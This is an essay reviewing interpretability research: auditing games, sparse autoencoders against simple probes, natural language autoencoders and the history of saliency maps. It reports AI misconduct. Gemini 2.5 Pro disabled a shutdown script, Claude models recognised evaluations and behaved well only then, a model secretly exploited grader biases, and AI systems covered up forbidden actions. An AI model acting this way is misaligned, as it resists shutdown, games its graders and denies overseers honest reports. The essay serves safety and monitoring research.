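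The prompt-editing experiment by Karvonen and colleagues tests the objection more directly, because nobody had planted the behaviours. SAEs, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders gave their agents no advantage, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games. The result held with agents from three different companies.

They suggest that planted behaviours leave a kind of evidence that natural ones lack. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, an auditor can list the concepts that are active just before the model answers and pick out any that are unrelated to the prompt. The secret word stands out because only the training would have put it there. In one of their natural examples, Google's Gemma 3 wrongly described the range of outputs of a short function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", and when the researchers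 renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Because the cause was in the prompt, no unrelated concept would have stood out. The auditor needed to know that the names had caused the error, and the tools almost never provided such a link. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal relationship in only 0.6% of cases.

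The two tests differ in their task as well as in the origin of the fault. In an auditing game, the agent has to come up with the right suspicion, whereas Karvonen and colleagues gave their agent a suspicion and asked whether it was correct. A tool could be good at the first task and useless for the second. Karvonen and colleagues also looked at four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle whether the tool helps with the first task. The test with a given suspicion also covers only behaviours that someone can explain by editing the prompt. Safety researchers most want these tools for behaviours that can't be explained that way, such as when a model behaves well because it has recognised a test without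 saying so.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to hide their faults when questioned, but a model that develops a fault by accident may not tend to hide it. Nobody knows which training method produces faults most like those of future models, so the researchers recommend testing every tool on models trained in many ways.

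## Comparing interpretability tools with simpler methods on practical tasks

An interpretability tool can find a planted fault and still not be worth using, if asking the model a few well-chosen questions would have found the fault sooner. In the auditing benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, the three best tools did not use the model's internals. Many researchers now judge a tool by whether it outperforms a simpler method on a task people need done.

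### From appearance to usefulness

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers often judged interpretability by whether they would know it when they saw it. They proposed testing explanations on real tasks with the people who do them, for example by measuring whether doctors diagnose better with an explanation than without one. Numerical measures are cheaper, but the two thought they made most sense once experiments with people had validated them.

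In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts from 2023, Casper concluded that an engineer learns little from attribution that they couldn't learn by inspecting the test examples. A heatmap explains the output for an image the engineer already has. If the output is wrong, the engineer can see that without the heatmap and can edit the image to find out why.

The COVID-19 classifier is a partial counterexample. DeGrave and colleagues could have noticed the tags by looking at the X-rays, but anyone used to reading X-rays has good reason to ignore the tags, and the heatmaps drew attention to them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives an older example from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used their attribution method to find a state-of-the-art ImageNet classifier. It also credits the discovery of induction heads with improving some later model designs.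 These successes show that interpretability has been useful, but not whether a simpler method would have led to the same results.

### SAEs against ordinary classifiers

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) directly compared SAEs with simpler methods for training probes, which predict something about a text from a model's activations. Researchers already use probes to detect safety-relevant properties. SAEs could reasonably be expected to help because, if latents stand for concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need fewer training examples and be less affected by misleading ones than a probe that uses thousands of raw activations.

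They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or happy tweets. For each task, they ranked an SAE's latents by

|average activation on "yes" examples − average activation on "no" examples|

and trained a probe on the top 16 or 128. The simple baselines were five standard kinds of classifier that used the activations directly. The measure was the chance that a probe gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example, so guessing scores 0.5.

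With many SAEs and settings to choose from, some combination will beat the other methods on some task by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. They picked the method that did best on validation data, recorded its score on separate test data, and checked whether that score improved when SAE probes were among the options. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. An extra option can lower the test score because it may do best on the validation data by chance.

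They then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as 2 examples, making one answer as rare as 5%, or giving up to half of the training examples the wrong label. SAEs brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers.

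The latents' descriptions help explain why a probe for the phrase "living room" failed, since one of the eight latents it relied on responded to materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent whose description best fitted the task raised the score by 0.024 on the altered texts, and by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment. An ordinary probe can't be pruned this way because it has no list of described latents. Using latents to find badly labelled or otherwise flawed datasets had looked promising, but Kantamneni and colleagues could get similar results from simple baselines.

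Kantamneni and colleagues got their main results on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B. They say SAEs may still be useful for other tasks, but because they used 113 datasets, an unlucky choice of task cannot explain the result.

### Detecting harmful requests and steering a model

In March 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results for SAEs on a task closer to its safety work, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The important test used types of prompt missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). An ordinary linear probe did very well. Probes restricted to a few SAE latents generalised worse, and retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

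*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tested SAEs on two Gemma models. Its main set of 500 concepts came from the descriptions of SAE latents, which ought to have favoured SAEs. One test was to detect whether a text contained a concept. One of the best methods used a direction calculated by subtracting the model's average activation on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it. The other test was to steer the model into writing about the concept while still following an instruction in fluent English. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive in either test. Their poor detection results were partly due to choosing each latent by its description, since detection improved a great deal when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent instead.

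Prompting can easily make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge, but it can't reliably change everything about a model's behavior. For example, a model that suspects it is being tested will probably keep suspecting it even if the tester asks it to stop. The result on prompting is therefore less relevant to safety work than the result on detection, where the winning method also used the model's activations.

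### Finding concepts nobody asked for

All of these comparisons started from a known concept and a set of labelled examples. The main defence of SAEs is that they are better suited to suggesting concepts that nobody had thought to look for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) calls SAEs a powerful tool for this kind of discovery, but argues that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it instead.

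Their example comes from a project on why language models invent facts. Researchers exploring SAE latents found some that responded to a person or place only if the model could recall facts about it, and others that responded only if it could not. Strengthening these latents could make a model invent answers instead of saying it did not know, or refuse simple questions it could have answered. No one could have trained a probe for this distinction before suspecting that it existed. After finding the latents, researchers could test for the distinction with an experiment on the model's answers, without relying on the SAE.

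This defence is reasonable, but it makes SAEs harder to evaluate. Discoveries have no labelled test set, and a list of good ones leaves out how many false leads the researchers followed. Auditing games come closest to a fair test because the auditor does not know the answer. In these games, SAEs have helped little unless researchers had trained them on the data that contained the fault.

### Why DeepMind and Anthropic changed direction

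Nanda and colleagues, all on the DeepMind team, explained in a December 2025 post why the team no longer had the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. They were disappointed by progress, including their own. SAEs still made large errors in reconstructing activations, with no sign that these would disappear, and backup mechanisms made ablations hard to interpret. Models had also become more worth studying, since some now cheated on tasks or detected that they were being tested. Robert Wiblin described the most ambitious version of the project as "probably dead" when introducing an interview with Nanda.

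Nanda and colleagues now start with a goal for future AI systems and choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that should track progress towards that goal. They regret having spent much of 2024 judging SAEs by their accuracy in reconstructing activations with few latents. They could not say what a somewhat smaller error would let anyone do. Six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, they felt they had learned little about whether SAEs would ever give an interpretable account of any activation, and they learned much more from the practical tests.

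Their leading example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had calculated the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

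DeepMind advises trying the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

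On December 3, Lindsey (2026) described in *Interpretability team priorities update* how the priorities of Anthropic's team had been changing for about a year. The team had mainly tried to split models into interpretable parts in order to reach a full account of how they compute. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

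One of Lindsey's reasons is that AI systems, including Claude, have recently attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what led to each incident. Lindsey also expects that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will become less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

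How an interpretability tool compares with simple baselines depends partly on how much of its reasoning the model writes down. DeepMind could explain Gemini's behaviour with little effort because the model's written reasoning contained the explanation. If later models write down less of their reasoning, reading the transcript will explain less, and a tool that performs worse than this baseline today might outperform it without having improved.

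### Putting activations into words

The natural language autoencoder (NLA) is the most prominent new tool of this period. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the SAE's list of latents with a few short passages of English. An NLA works in three steps:

1. A copy of the model, called the verbaliser, receives an activation h in the place where it would normally receive a word's embedding, and writes a description of it.
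2. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² smaller. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

They report the result as

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean activation‖²)

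On this measure, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, and without initial training the verbaliser wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read each text and imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. A penalty later kept the verbaliser from drifting too far from the style of these summaries. Because the verbaliser learned to write plausible accounts of a model's thoughts before it was rewarded for reconstructing any activation, its fluency is not evidence that a description is right.

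### How researchers checked the descriptions

The most striking case involved a fault that nobody had planted: early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore searched for training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found some. These examples confirmed the suspicion independently of the descriptions, and it is hard to think of a question that would have led to it directly.

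The researchers also edited descriptions to test whether the model's behaviour would change. Opus 4.6 usually completed a couplet about a carrot with the rhyme "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The steering worked only about half the time, making the new line end in "mouse" or a rhyme for it.

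The descriptions often get details wrong. For a passage on Korean history, a description might name a historical source that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so the damage is a poor test of whether any single claim is true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

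The verbaliser might use a private code, hiding information in its choice of words. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, which is good evidence against this. The verbaliser might also just repeat the text the model is reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some of this, but they trained on activations from texts longer than the descriptions, which have fewer than 500 tokens, so the verbaliser could not repeat everything.

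For safety, the most important use is detecting when a model suspects a test without writing so. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response as aware if the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test. This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests, and in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model's own output never mentioned a test. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate. However, on an evaluation that gives the model an incentive to blackmail someone, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model's responses openly stated it, so a low rate does not prove that a model is unaware.

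### NLAs against simple baselines

NLAs have a mixed record of usefulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLA descriptions revealed facts such as a user's occupation, and scores rose during training, in one case from 83% to 86%. But they acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all of these tests. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports other researchers' findings that existing benchmarks for such tools can be solved from the transcript alone, and that the tools' outputs often reflect their own knowledge instead of the tested model's.

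NLAs did better in an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploited known biases in its grader. An agent with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, while SAEs gave no reliable help. When the agent could search the documents that had taught the model about these biases, searching worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing. Two of the researchers' choices may have made the NLA look more useful than it was. They read a layer where earlier work had already located the relevant concept, and the output of an NLA at a later layer did not mention the root cause. They also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, although they checked the new rules against reports they had graded by hand.

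NLAs have also been tried as a starting point for activation oracles. A simpler method, which trains a model to reproduce the words just before the activation, was often as good and took less compute.

Later experiments used models with a secret word that they hint at but never say, so a description that only repeated the text would not reveal the word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested 12 of these models, using NLAs trained on the original models, which had no secret word. The descriptions named a secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead described the difference between the altered and original models' activations, and recovered the word for most of the models they tried. These results are evidence that NLAs read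 something from the activations, though a verbaliser might also guess the word from the hints.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Anthropic's public introduction, *Natural language autoencoders*, says that researchers consider an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld argue that this is the wrong test. For example, a description might link an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", then add that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first half to find the right activation. If the second half, which says what the activation does, adds nothing to the reconstruction, replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would not lower the score.

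Neither the deletion experiment nor the tests of awareness answer this objection. The deletion experiment covered only claims about the input text. The tests of awareness show that some internal state differs between evaluations and ordinary use, but a state that recorded only the artificial style of the prompts would differ in the same way. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also disputes the use of reconstruction as a test of faithfulness and judges each claim in a description separately.

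Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that their objective does not force descriptions to be faithful, and advise users to treat the descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this works for the Russian answers, because someone could check the training data, but not for hidden deception in a real model, because there may be nothing to check against. They propose testing a sample of claims by editing each one and steering the model with the resulting difference in the reconstruction, as in the rhyme experiment. If an edit does not change the reconstruction, the score is not evidence for that claim.

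### Objections to judging by usefulness

A proxy task can stop tracking the goal behind it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test full of such admissions but miss any model that lies more carefully. They recommend checking regularly for gaps between the task and the goal and changing the task when they appear, but someone has to think of a gap before checking for it.

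A method can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose meaningless highlights improve users' decisions without explaining anything. Similarly, subtracting the direction from Sonnet 4.5 changed Anthropic's test results in a useful way without explaining anything, and Nanda and colleagues say the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

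*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that competition with black-box tools favors whichever methods perform best, whether or not they bring understanding, and that NLAs fail by both measures. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that important discoveries rarely come from people who plan for practical results within ten years, and asks whether Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues described a compromise in which Lindsey's team at Anthropic explored freely, sometimes for a month or two, and used a practical task mainly to check its findings.

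Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the bottom-up approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a large network's behaviour comes from too many small interactions to compress into an explanation a person could follow. They think AI researchers should begin with large-scale patterns in a model's activations, just as meteorologists predict storms without tracking molecules. The probes and steering directions that beat SAEs are tools of roughly this kind, so the comparisons fit their view. But those comparisons tested particular SAEs on particular tasks, and an SAE's failure to find a model's concepts does not prove that they cannot be found. Nanda and colleagues still consider complete reverse-engineering one bet among several, and say that it might work with more time and investment.

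## How far the failures of saliency influenced safety researchers

Many of the tests researchers now run on circuits and SAEs resemble earlier tests of saliency maps, but both groups could have had the same idea independently or borrowed it from a third field. Better evidence of influence comes from what researchers wrote at the time, whom they cited and what they later recalled. This evidence suggests that the failures of saliency strongly influenced what safety researchers chose to study, but had less influence on how they tested it.

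### From saliency maps to circuits

Chris Olah, who later coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", had used attribution himself. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, combined it with pictures of what single neurons respond to. They had two objections to ordinary saliency maps: a single pixel means little by itself, and a map usually covers only one class at a time. They kept the arithmetic but applied it inside the network, for example to find out how much a detector of floppy ears contributed to the answer "Labrador retriever":

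contribution of a neuron = its activation × ∂(class score)/∂(activation)

This is gradient times input, with a neuron in place of a pixel.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" acknowledges, in a discussion of trust near its end, that recent work suggested many current attribution techniques were unreliable, and it cites the paper by Kindermans and colleagues on maps that change when every image is shifted. It argues that attribution between neighbouring layers is well founded because the connection between them is almost linear. For layers further apart, the only support it offers is the researchers' experience that the results were more consistent than attribution to pixels, which is weak evidence. The argument about neighbouring layers has held up better, and Anthropic's attribution graphs of 2025 also rely on linearity.

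Olah's group was also in direct contact with the people inventing and testing saliency methods. Qiqi Yan, one of the three inventors of integrated gradients, reviewed the 2018 article. Justin Gilmer, its acting editor, was the second author of the paper that introduced the random-model control seven months later.

Olah explained the name in two social media posts from 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote. In one, he said he introduced the term to distinguish his work on circuits from other work of around 2018, "notably saliency maps". Many of his colleagues at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, had been deeply sceptical of such maps. In the other, he recalled that on a walk shortly before he left Google, a senior colleague who had been put off by saliency maps told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would make such people give his work a second look.

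These statements are first-hand, but Olah made them four years after the term first appeared in public. He did not mention saliency when he told an audience what seems to be the same story in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023). The two versions are compatible, and the later one is more specific. The statements are good evidence that saliency maps had damaged the reputation of interpretability research and that Olah wanted to escape that damage, but they are not evidence that he adopted the tests that had exposed the maps' failures.

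Olah also had a reason to abandon saliency maps that would have applied even if they had worked. In *Interpretability*, written for a 2021 call for research proposals by Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, he described the goal as turning trained networks into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors can catch safety problems nobody anticipated. In the 2023 talk, he said he most wanted to be able to state that a model would never deliberately do a certain thing in any situation. A heatmap explains one output for one input, so even a perfectly faithful heatmap could not support such a statement.

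### What the first circuits essay used as evidence

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's circuits research in *Zoom In*. They argued that claims about small circuits can be falsified, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. Their main example was a group of neurons in an image network that seemed to detect curves, and they gave seven arguments that the neurons did so. For one, they rotated an image of a curve. The neuron that had responded to it gradually stopped responding, and the neuron for the next orientation became active. For the most demanding argument, they wrote the weights of a curve detector by hand and found that it behaved much like the learned ones.

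None of the essay's seven arguments relies on a random-model control, and the essay does not cite the 2018 paper that introduced that control. It does quote Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, as saying of interpretability, "I don't think we even have the right definitions."

Circuits research needed randomized-weight controls less than saliency maps did, because an algorithm read directly from the weights has to change when the weights do, whereas a heatmap can look almost the same. The labels given to individual neurons or latents still need these controls. These labels depend on which inputs activate the neuron or latent, and later experiments with SAEs showed that researchers can also find sensible labels for parts of an untrained model.

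### A warning about intuition

The most direct attempt to draw a general lesson from saliency came from two researchers at Facebook. Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition, and they opened with an example from statistics. On the familiar bell curve, most values lie near the centre. With many dimensions, almost none do. If a point has n independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, then

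(distance from the centre)² = x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²

has an average of n and varies comparatively little. For n = 10,000, the distance is almost always between 98 and 102. The points form a thin shell, like a soap bubble, which someone who pictured a hill-shaped curve would never guess. Neural networks also have thousands of dimensions, so intuitions about them need testing in the same way.

Morcos and Leavitt's first case was saliency maps. By emphasising edges, which also stand out to people, the maps gave researchers "the answer we wanted to hear regardless of whether or not it was true". Morcos and Leavitt also cited two experiments that tested whether the maps helped people predict a model's behaviour. The maps did not improve predictions in a 2017 experiment with a model that answered questions about pictures, and they helped only a little in a 2020 experiment with an image classifier.

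Morcos and Leavitt's second case was research on single neurons, and they named several of Olah's articles, including *Zoom In*. Researchers often search for the image that activates a neuron most strongly and treat it as a picture of what the neuron detects. To show how this can go wrong, Morcos and Leavitt repeated another researcher's example, in which the search may produce a plain grey square for a neuron that responds to random static. They also described a 2018 study, led by Morcos, that removed neurons from trained image networks and found that neurons responding mainly to one class were no more important than neurons with no obvious meaning.

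Removing a neuron from a trained network shows how much the network relies on it, but not whether the network had to learn such neurons to do its task. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained new networks with a penalty for neurons that favoured particular classes. These networks mostly did as well as ordinary ones and sometimes better.

This criticism applied only partly to *Zoom In*. The paper defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, which may or may not be a single neuron, and it discussed neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Its curve detectors had also passed tests that did not depend on pictures. But Morcos and Leavitt were right that the danger remained after researchers moved on from saliency maps, because an image that seems to show what a neuron detects is as persuasive as a heatmap and can be just as wrong.

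They advised researchers to state in advance what result would prove them wrong. The claim that networks contain neurons for particular features is a weak hypothesis, since finding a few such neurons reveals little about how the network works. They suggested a stronger hypothesis about curves. If the network relies on single curve neurons, removing them should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing more selective neurons should reduce it more. If it relies instead on directions spread across many neurons, removing one such direction should reduce accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

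It is hard to tell how much Morcos and Leavitt's warning changed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi made falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability in 2025, and they cite Morcos and Leavitt as an overview of earlier interpretability research. But *Zoom In* had called for falsifiable claims earlier in 2020, so safety researchers did not need Morcos and Leavitt for the idea.

### Two communities studying the same models

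In 2021, Olah and several colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned from image networks to language models. Their approach had been new in computer vision but, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it continued work that language researchers were already doing. Those researchers had held a popular interpretability workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and the main conference in their field gave interpretability its own track in 2020. They had studied attention maps, single neurons and probes, and had argued about the weaknesses of each.

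Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether. They joined because they believed AI might threaten human existence and that understanding it could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many people in the older community did not know this work existed.

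When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, the older community complained that they were repeating earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of research on its topic. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe found that the two groups had repeated the same debates about method, such as whether a correlation is enough and how flexible a mapping between activations and concepts may be. Sutter and colleagues proved a theorem about the second question in 2025.

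Wiegreffe took part in the 2019 attention debate, so this history comes from one side. But it quotes public statements from both sides and credits the newcomers with making the field popular.

The meaning of "mechanistic" also broadened. In its strictest sense, it described research that finds the causal steps inside a model. People then used it for any study of a model's internals, for anything produced by the safety-minded community, and finally for interpretability research in general. By 2024 the community had given up the distinction the name was meant to mark, because it was itself using a form of gradient attribution called attribution patching.

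The separation makes it hard to measure influence by counting publications. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and for 2024 found 960 works on "interpretable machine learning" but only 23 that combined "mechanistic interpretability" with "machine learning". Much of the missing work was on blogs and forums that such databases do not cover, so a search of indexed papers would miss many places where a safety researcher might have discussed saliency.

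### When safety researchers took up each test

The table lists early, well-known uses of four kinds of test and the clearest sign that later researchers knew of the earlier work. A removal control is a deletion or ablation test.

| Test | On feature attribution | On safety-motivated methods | Clearest link between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-model control | 2018: Adebayo and colleagues | 2023: Bricken and colleagues, on an SAE | Heap and colleagues (2025) cite Adebayo and colleagues |
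| Removal control | 2015: Samek and colleagues; 2018: Hooker and colleagues, with retraining | 2022: Olsson and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | Zhang and Nanda (2023) cite Hooker and colleagues |
| Planted fault | 2020: Adebayo and colleagues | 2023: Casper and colleagues, in image classifiers; 2025: Marks and colleagues, in a language model | Casper and colleagues criticise the 2020 test and modify it |
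| Simple baseline | 2018: edge detectors and random rankings | 2023: random directions, by Cunningham and colleagues; 2025: ordinary probes, by Kantamneni and colleagues | The title of Korznikov and colleagues' 2026 paper echoes the 2018 "Sanity Checks" |

Safety researchers knew about the random-model control early but did not make it routine. Large-scale use of SAEs on language models began only in 2023, and Bricken and colleagues ran the control in the same paper that made the method famous, so the initial delay was shorter than it looks from the dates. The automated scores failed the control in that paper's appendix, but no other group made this problem the subject of a paper until 2025.

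Safety researchers were quick to use the basic idea of testing by removal, and circuit research included ablations from its first years on language models. Zhang and Nanda also took a more specific lesson from saliency research by heeding Hooker and colleagues' warning about unnatural inputs.

Planted faults have the clearest line of descent, because Casper and colleagues designed their triggers partly in response to the 2020 test.

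Safety researchers' delay in comparing SAEs with simple baselines is the hardest to excuse. Probes are older than SAEs, and language researchers had been criticising one another for missing controls since at least 2019. A thorough comparison on practical tasks was technically possible in 2023.

### Other places the standards could have come from

A sceptic could accept all of these dates and still argue that saliency was a minor influence. Safety researchers' main standard of evidence is intervention, and the theory behind it comes largely from research on causal inference. Many of them credited activation patching to a 2022 paper on how a language model recalls facts, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two 2020 papers on language models, one by Vig and colleagues and the other by Geiger and colleagues.

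Neuroscience is another well-documented influence. Three of Olah and colleagues' seven arguments about curve detectors rely on classic methods for studying vision in animals, and they wrote that their evidence seemed to meet neuroscientists' standards. They thanked the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about not using tuning curves, which show how a neuron's response changes as the stimulus changes, and said this had made their work much stronger. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka trace the approach further back, to philosophers who held that explaining a phenomenon means identifying its parts, what each part does and how they are organised.

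Even the random-model control may not have come from the work on saliency maps. In 2018 and 2019, language researchers found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Someone testing an SAE on a random model in 2023 could have got the idea from that research, from the saliency work, or from ordinary scientific training.

This account explains the methods of circuit research better than the saliency account does. *Zoom In* describes its debt to neuroscience in detail and cites none of the best-known tests of saliency maps. According to the essay, Olah began trying to understand neurons through their weights in 2018, the same year the random-model control appeared, so that test is unlikely to have first led him to study the inside of networks.

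But it does not explain the name "mechanistic interpretability", which Olah attributes to the reputation of saliency maps, or why Heap and colleagues presented their experiment as a successor to the one on saliency maps when they could have cited only the work on random embeddings. Most likely, the failures of saliency maps first gave safety researchers a reason to study something else, while other fields supplied most of their early methods. The tests of saliency maps became important to them mainly after 2023, when SAEs started to produce large numbers of plausible labels that needed checking.

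### Proposals for shared standards

In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that interpretability had no agreed way to judge its results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks, as in the rest of machine learning, and others wanted studies with users. Olah's group preferred to study a network as a biologist studies an organism, making claims that an experiment could refute.

Six years later, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that there was still no agreement. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached opposite conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper then showed that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their methods differed. Someone deciding whether to use a model in a hospital would not have known which of the first two papers to believe.

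Their remedy has three parts:

- A public platform would collect results that rarely become papers, such as failed replications, small counterexamples and comments on published work. Much of this information now disappears into chat servers and social media threads.
- Researchers would turn the practices that prove useful there into written guidelines, which anyone could challenge with new evidence.
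- An auditing system would record which experiments, assumptions and earlier claims each new claim depends on.

The plan's table of common pitfalls includes missing sanity checks and cites Adebayo and colleagues' work on saliency maps. The remedy is for auditors to run a method on models or data where it should fail and confirm that the results get worse. Other remedies in the table include negative examples, tests on new kinds of input, and interventions to support causal claims.

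Lan and colleagues cite precedents from other fields. In 2001, biologists agreed on the minimum information a paper must report about an experiment measuring the activity of many genes at once, and medical researchers share a system for grading the certainty of evidence. Interpretability methods change faster than those in either field, so Lan and colleagues want guidelines that researchers can revise at any time. They admit the platform will be of little use unless many people take part.

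Other proposals, such as the reporting rules in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and the frozen controls of Korznikov and colleagues, apply to individual papers. The organisation Second Look Research has begun to replicate published work on interpretability and AI safety.

Lan and colleagues warn that a study can pass a checklist and give a false sense of rigour. The 2023 SAE paper illustrates this risk. It included a random-model control and published the result, so it would have satisfied a rule that required only such a control. To catch the problem with the automated scores, the rule would also have to require researchers to check whether the method's main measure distinguished the trained model from the random one, and to state what they would stop claiming if it did not.
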